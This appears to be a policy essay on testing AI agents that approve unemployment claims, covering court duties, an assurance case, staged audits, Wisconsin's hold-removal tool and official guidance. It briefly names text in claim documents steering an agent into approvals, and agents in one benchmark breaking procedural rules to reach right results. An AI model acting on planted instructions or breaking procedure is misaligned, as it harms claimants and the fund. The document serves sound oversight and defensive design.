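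*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) offers three tests of whether a person's involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on their own judgment in the time available. An agency could check this from its records. If reviewers have 90 seconds per file and an override takes ten minutes, they lack that power even if their job description grants it.

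British courts may already be able to enforce some human oversight of AI agents. In the 1970s the education secretary ordered Tameside council to drop its plan to keep grammar schools, without finding out whether the council could select pupils in time if teachers refused to help. The House of Lords, then the highest court, examined whether he had taken reasonable steps to inform himself, and Lord Diplock thought he had not. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that officials have the same duty when they rely heavily on an AI recommendation, and that they must inform themselves about the system's reliability as well as the facts of the case.

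The duty to inquire is fairly weak, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision when an authority depends on that system. A caseworker cannot measure an agent's error rate alone, so in practice the agency would have to do it. If the courts accepted Huq's argument, an agency that had never tested its agent would find it hard to defend a refusal, even if an official had signed it.

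## An assurance case for one benefit decision

An agency that has to explain to a court why it trusts an agent needs an argument as well as test results. Engineers of nuclear plants and railways write an assurance case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. In the example here, an imaginary American state wants an agent to approve straightforward unemployment claims and defer the rest to its adjudicators. The state's thresholds and caseloads are invented, but real agencies have faced most of the same problems.

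### What ready-made tests can supply

The easiest evidence to obtain would be a public benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm and colleagues drew on theories of automation and bureaucracy, including those of Lipsky and of Bovens and Zouridis, to derive six criteria for a benchmark that could guide a public body. They then searched a preprint server and the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences, and used a language model to sort 1,304 papers, which left 518 benchmarks for agents.

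| Criterion | What it requires | Share of the 518 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Tasks depend on one another, so an error in fact-finding carries over into the decision | 22.6% |
| Realism | Real work and documents, in realistic proportions | 59.5% |
| Public sector | Tasks that public bodies perform, or that face the same legal demands | 2.1% |
| Performance | A general measure such as accuracy | All |
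| Cost | What the agent costs to run | 20.7% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of people | 1.9% |

The 518 included 308 that were realistic. Of these, 94 also tested a process, and eight of those 94 concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Even if they had, the state would have learned little from them about unemployment claims, because their subjects were courts, climate finance, logistics and security.

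The researchers checked the model's sorting by labelling 54 papers by hand, with two people to a paper. On the process criterion, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the model accepted three times as many papers as the people did. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that a model that accepts so many papers is unlikely to have missed a complete benchmark. But on public-sector relevance the model was stricter, accepting 15% of papers against the people's 24%, so there may be more than eight relevant benchmarks. The main finding still holds, because only one of all 518 benchmarks, public-sector or not, reported both cost and fairness.

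The search also predates tests such as BABA-Bench. But even a benchmark that met every criterion would not contain this state's law, forms or claimants. The department can use benchmarks to shortlist models, but it then has to test them on its own work.

### The claim and its conditions

The department's top-level claim is that letting the agent approve these cases is lawful and does no more harm than the present procedure, provided that five conditions hold.

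- The claimant reports a layoff and the employer confirms it.
- Ordinary software checks from wage records that she earned enough, and calculates the amount.
- The agent can approve or defer. It cannot refuse a claim, reduce a payment or accuse anyone of fraud.
- The department uses one named version of the model, the instructions and the internal guide.
- The agent approves at most 200 claims a day until the department has evidence for more.

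Software handles the arithmetic, and the agent reads the free text and attachments. A claimant may tick "laid off" but add that it happened after an argument about her shifts, or her employer may confirm a lack of work but attach two written warnings. Software that looks only at the boxes would approve the claim in either case, whereas the agent should notice the contradiction and defer.

A wrong approval costs the unemployment fund money, and a needless deferral makes the claimant wait. Both usually do less harm than a wrongful refusal, which the agent cannot issue. But a deferral does little harm only if an adjudicator takes up the claim soon.

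Wisconsin ran a tool of this kind during the pandemic. When the state cannot confirm a claimant's eligibility, it places a "hold" on the claim until staff investigate. Google and a partner company built a predictive model from almost three million earlier hold decisions. The department removed the holds that the model rated safe and left the others to staff, so it could say that nobody lost benefits because of the model.

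The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau reported in December 2021 that the tool had removed 169,257 holds in about six months. The department projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8%. In one week of December 2020, the tool removed 45,913 holds at a projected error rate of about 23%, which implies more than 10,000 mistakes, though not every removed hold led to a payment. The department had set no error rate above which managers would reject a batch, and it never checked a sample of the removed holds.

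The department replied that its models "were and continue to be accurate", because it had tested them on the original data and the law had not changed since. The auditors answered that the department had tested the models before use, whereas they had asked for monitoring during use. Ho and colleagues quote a senior official as saying the AI "made no mistakes".

The tool may still have been better than the alternative, since about 65,000 people had been waiting for staff to review their claims. Federal reviewers find fault with around 30% of decisions on a broader measure that includes poor explanations. Nobody checked the tool's decisions against the staff's, so we can't tell whether it was better.

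### Six branches of evidence

The top-level claim holds only if six narrower ones do.

| Branch | What the department must show | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An agent may approve these claims | Written answer from the US Labor Department, and advice from a lawyer outside the project | A refusal, or no answer |
| Correct decisions | Serious errors are no more common than among adjudicators | Random audits of both by people who do not know who decided | A higher error rate |
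| Correct procedure | The employer had its say, and every fact used has a source | A program that checks the log of every claim | An approval that rests on an unconfirmed fact, even if it is right |
| Fairness | No group gets more wrong decisions or waits much longer | Separate audits, deferral rates, paired files | A gap that the facts of the claims do not explain |
| Security | Text in a document cannot bring about an approval | Attacks by outside testers | One successful attack |
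| Recovery | The department can find and repair its errors | Drills with planted faults | A drill that misses affected claimants |

Strength in one branch cannot make up for weakness in another. The case for an agent that is right 99.99% of the time still fails if no law lets the agent decide. Legal authority is probably the weakest branch, because federal rules reserve eligibility decisions for civil servants hired on merit. Wisconsin's auditors told the state to get written assurance from the Labor Department that the state's tool was permissible. Without such assurance, the imaginary state would still have to have an adjudicator decide every claim.

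Procedure needs its own evidence, because an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, as many did in BABA-Bench.

The department has to choose a definition of fairness. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish between equal performance for all groups and a minimum standard that every group must reach. A minimum standard suits wrong approvals, since a high error rate for one group is no more acceptable when another group's is just as high. Deferrals should be compared between groups, because if the agent immediately approves 60% of layoff claims written in English and 35% of those in Spanish, Spanish speakers wait longer even if every decision is right. The department can count every deferral without an audit. To find out whether language itself causes the gap, it can translate claims and run both versions through the agent.

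### Five stages

An approval counts as a serious error here if two experienced adjudicators would each have refused the claim or held it back for more facts. The adjudicators read the complete file separately, without knowing who decided the claim.

| Stage | Measure | Threshold for moving on | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 2,000 closed claims | Serious errors among about 600 approvals, and deferrals on files from which testers removed a fact | No serious errors, and at least 95% of the altered files deferred | An approval caused by a planted instruction |
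| Silent running beside staff | 3,000 approvals the agent would have given | No serious errors | A change of model that the supplier did not announce |
| Randomised rollout, with an adjudicator confirming each approval | Errors and waiting times in two groups of 2,300 claims | No more errors than the staff group, and faster payment | Adjudicators miss more than a fifth of deliberately wrong drafts |
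| Limited live use, up to 200 approvals a day | 3,000 audits over three months, with extra audits for small groups | At most one serious error | Two serious errors, or any action outside the agent's permissions |
| Wider use, about 1,000 approvals a week | 60 random audits a week | Continues while audits stay clean | Two serious errors in a four-week period |

Replaying closed claims is quick, but a closed file contains evidence obtained after the agent would have read it, such as the payslip an adjudicator obtained in week three. The department therefore has to cut each file back to what it held on the day the agent would have read it. Adjudicators should also decide the replayed claims afresh instead of relying on the old decisions to check the agent's answers, because an office's everyday work can be worse than what its staff do in a trial, as it was in Colorado.

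During silent running, the agent reads claims as they arrive, but only the evaluators see its output. This tests the agent on current layoffs and forms without risk to claimants. Silent running cannot show how adjudicators would behave if they saw the agent's proposal.

The randomised rollout fills that gap. A lottery sends half of the eligible claims through the old procedure and half through the new one, so a difference in errors or waiting times comes from the procedure, not the claims. If staff wrongly approve 2% of these claims and the new procedure wrongly approves 1%, the department needs roughly 2,300 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

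The test has to include the staff who use the software, as the US tax service learned in 1989. According to Ho and colleagues, the service piloted software that guided staff through taxpayers' telephone questions, and accuracy appeared to improve by 21%. Government auditors then found that the service had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the software had been tested more.

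The agent approves claims by itself only in limited live use. Claimants and the firms that advise them can then start to learn which wording gets a claim approved, and no earlier stage could reveal this learning.

### What 3,000 clean audits prove

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's approvals are serious errors. The chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

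p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 3,000 audits find no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious error rate is 0.1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. Even after passing, an agent that approves 50,000 claims a year could still make about 50 serious errors a year.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 2% of approvals go to seasonal farm workers, 3,000 random audits include only about 60 of their approvals. If those 60 audits find no errors, the upper bound on the group's error rate is 4.9%, so nearly one in twenty of their approvals could be wrong. The overall bound would still hold if all the errors were in this group, because 4.9% of 2% is just under 0.1%.

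To reach a 0.1% bound for this group by random sampling, the department would need 150,000 audits. If it selected the group's claims deliberately, 300 clean audits would lower the bound to 1%. But the group receives only 1,000 of the 50,000 approvals each year, so even if the department audited all of them, it would need three years to reach 0.1%. It could accept weaker evidence for this group, or exclude them from the agent's work and leave them in the slower queue, but it should at least make that choice openly.

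A rule that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. The table shows what happens to an agent whose true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit.

| Serious errors allowed | Audits needed for a 0.1% bound | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |

The department has to choose a row before it starts auditing. If it aims for 3,000 clean audits but continues to 7,750 under the more lenient rule whenever it finds an error, an agent at the 0.1% limit has about an 8.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

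All these figures assume that auditors catch every serious error. If they catch 80%, the 0.1% bound becomes 0.125%, and if they catch only 40%, as hurried reviewers might, it becomes 0.25%. The department can measure the auditors' detection rate by planting errors, as it does for its reviewers.

The weekly audits in the last stage are meant to catch sudden changes. With 240 audits every four weeks, an agent with a 0.05% error rate would trigger the stopping rule by chance in fewer than one in a hundred four-week periods. If its error rate jumped to 2%, the rule would stop it within four weeks about 95% of the time. A rise to 0.3% would usually go unnoticed for months, so the department also needs to monitor complaints and employers' objections, and to review all the audits together each year.

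### Why appeals and old results are poor evidence

The audits are needed even though evaluators can count appeals for free, because many wrongful refusals may never be appealed. TMJ4, a Milwaukee television station, reported that about 20% of people who are refused unemployment benefits in Wisconsin appeal. If wrongly refused applicants appeal at that rate and win four times in five, only 16 of every 100 wrongful refusals will be reversed.

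Appeals are even less useful as evidence of errors by the agent in this example. A claimant who receives money by mistake will rarely object, though her employer might if it notices. A claimant whose case the agent deferred has no decision to appeal. The department could therefore receive no appeals even if the agent made many errors.

The 3,000 clean audits can also go out of date, because they cover only one version of the model, working with one set of instructions on one mix of claims. A newer version may be better on average and still misread a form that the old one handled well. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps the product name, the audits can stop applying without any visible change.

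After each update, the department can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 files and have adjudicators read only those where the outcomes differ, rather than start again from nothing. If 12 files differ, that takes a day's work. The remaining files need no new review, because the earlier audits cover those outcomes. But the department must add recent claims to the set, or the test files will gradually stop resembling the claims it handles. It also needs a contract that lets it keep or restore the old version. Ho and colleagues note that federal procurement guidance encourages agencies to require a return to the old version when a new one performs badly.

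A change in the benefit claims can also invalidate the evidence. If a large factory closes and its lawyers attach a settlement agreement to every claim, the agent has to process thousands of documents of a kind the audits never included.

### Is evaluation part of due process?

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies already have a legal duty to collect this kind of evidence, because the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* depends partly on how often a procedure produces wrong decisions.

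The rest of the argument concerns appeals, which can correct individual decisions but probably do little for the accuracy of the system. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw proposed in 1974 that due process should rest more on the agency's own quality control. Ho and colleagues apply this idea to AI, where one small change to a tool can affect thousands of decisions.

The lawsuits over Michigan's MiDAS system illustrate this complaint about courts. Much of the federal case depended on the wording of the notices people had received, and the supervisors escaped liability because they had not violated clearly established law. The judges did not examine how the agency could have built a better system. Leaving everything to people doesn't protect an agency from lawsuits either. In Missouri, an understaffed office denied people food assistance for missing interviews that it had made nearly impossible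 to arrange, and a federal court ordered monitoring of its performance.

Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law explicitly requires an evaluation that includes a comparison with human performance. American courts have also been reluctant to order agencies to conduct studies. Ho and colleagues' reading of *Mathews* is therefore a proposal for how courts should apply it, and an agency could still win a case without doing what they ask.

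One objection is the cost of testing. More pointedly, a duty to test only AI penalises agencies that try to improve, since agencies rarely measure how well their staff do the same work. If every tool needs years of study, an agency will keep its failing procedure, which nobody has tested. In response, Ho and colleagues propose lighter tests for low-risk tools such as document scanners, leeway for small pilots with a reliable fallback, and permission to measure staff and AI at the same time where no earlier figures exist. They would put more weight on monitoring during use than on testing beforehand. Software that decides claims alone would still face the most demanding tests, including field experiments.

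In the imaginary state, each of the 3,000 audits takes two adjudicators half an hour each, for a total of 3,000 hours, or nearly two people's work for a year. If the agent saves 15 minutes on each of 50,000 approvals a year, it frees 12,500 hours, so testing is worthwhile at that scale. A small state with 5,000 such claims a year would save only 1,250 hours but would need just as many audits to reach the same confidence. It would do better to share tests with states that have similar laws, or to leave the work with its staff.

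Deciding who should define quality is harder. If the department writes the test, it can leave out whatever it does badly, and a test based on its own reading of the law would have cleared Robodebt. Outsiders may also choose badly. When government auditors began testing the tax service's telephone advice in the 1970s, the service disputed their methods, and the auditors admitted that nobody knew what a representative set of questions was. The service eventually built its own test, and by 1989 the auditors had confirmed that its results were reliable. Both sides then had a measure they accepted, though reaching it took a decade.

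Claimants are also owed more than accuracy. Mashaw criticised *Mathews* for neglecting dignity and trust, and a department could meet every threshold in the table above while sending letters that nobody understands. The imaginary state could ask claimants' lawyers, employers and appeal judges to help define a serious error before there are any results, and let the state auditor draw the samples. An employers' association will worry about wrong approvals, and a legal aid office about deferrals that last two months, so the department should publish a figure for each instead of merging them into one score.

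### What official guidance adds

Singapore has the most detailed general guidance on agents. MDDI announced it in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA, the country's digital regulator, revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. In the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA asks organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare users.

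IMDA's most useful distinction is between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). The agent in the assurance case has a very small action-space and, in the later stages, full autonomy within it. That is easier to defend than an agent that can change any record but must ask first, because reviewers get used to approving requests. IMDA also recommends human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and regular checks on how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

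The framework also recommends gradual rollout. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia cites GovTech, Singapore's digital services agency, which introduced coding assistants within the government in phases. This is a weak precedent for benefits decisions, because a programmer can run faulty code and see it fail, but a wrong approval looks the same as a right one. The framework addresses organisations of every kind, so a benefits agency still has to set its own error thresholds.

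American work is more technical and less complete. The standards institute NIST started a programme on agents in February. *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes the programme as covering security, identity and the ability of systems to work together. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, its listening sessions were for finance, health care and education. In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), part of a series on how systems can identify an agent and determine what it is allowed to do. This matters for the security branch because the department's payment system has to distinguish this agent from every other program.

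Testers can select attacks from a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, which NIST (2026) opened for comment until 18 December. The American documents now use the term "super intelligence" where most others use "AI".

Guidance on incidents is still being developed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents, though they may also suit organisations that use such agents. It defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the operator's rules or safeguards. An agent that wrongly approves 500 claims while following its instructions does not cause a control incident under this definition. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is broader and includes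 harm from malfunctions, but it lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

The two bodies of guidance complement each other fairly well. Singapore's helps a department organise the case, and the American documents help with the security branch and parts of the recovery branch. Neither can be used to determine how many wrong approvals an unemployment programme should tolerate, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

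### Finding and repairing errors

Some errors will get through at any threshold. The recovery branch has to show that these errors stay few, that the department can find them, and that claimants do not bear the consequences.

The agent's limited permissions restrict how many claims a fault can affect. The agent can read one claim at a time and set one field to "approve" or "defer". It cannot access bank details, and separate software limits it to 200 claims a day. A fault that went unnoticed for ten working days could affect at most 2,000 claims, however badly the agent behaved.

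Mistakes do less harm when they can be reversed. The department pays unemployment benefits weekly, so it can stop payments after a mistaken approval before most of the money has gone. It cannot take back a letter that discloses the claimant's medical history to her former employer. The agent should therefore send no letters of its own, and a person should approve any disclosure that the standard form does not already include.

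To find the errors, the department needs a log that the agent cannot edit. For each claim, the log should hold the documents as they were that day, the facts the agent took from each, every action the agent took, and the versions of the model and instructions. The joint American practices likewise call for collecting and retaining evidence, and checking that containment works before an agent resumes. Because these logs contain a lot of personal data, the department also has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

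A drill can test whether the log is good enough. An evaluator plants a fault in a copy of the system, such as reading one employer's severance payments as ordinary wages, then gives the recovery team one affected claim and asks it to find the others. If the fault affected 40 others and the team finds 31, nine people would have gone without a correction in a real failure, so the log or the search is inadequate.

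The last step is compensation, and the state must first decide who bears the loss from a mistaken approval. Wisconsin law bars the state from collecting overpayments that result from the department's own error. The imaginary state should adopt the same rule for claimants who answered truthfully. Otherwise mistaken approvals would become debts, and the agent would have produced a milder version of Robodebt. With 50,000 approvals a year, a 0.1% error rate and an average loss of $4,000, the rule would cost $200,000 a year. At a 5% error rate it would cost $10 million, so the department also has a financial reason to audit.

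Claimants who wait too long because of a needless deferral should receive a fixed sum automatically, without having to prove a loss.
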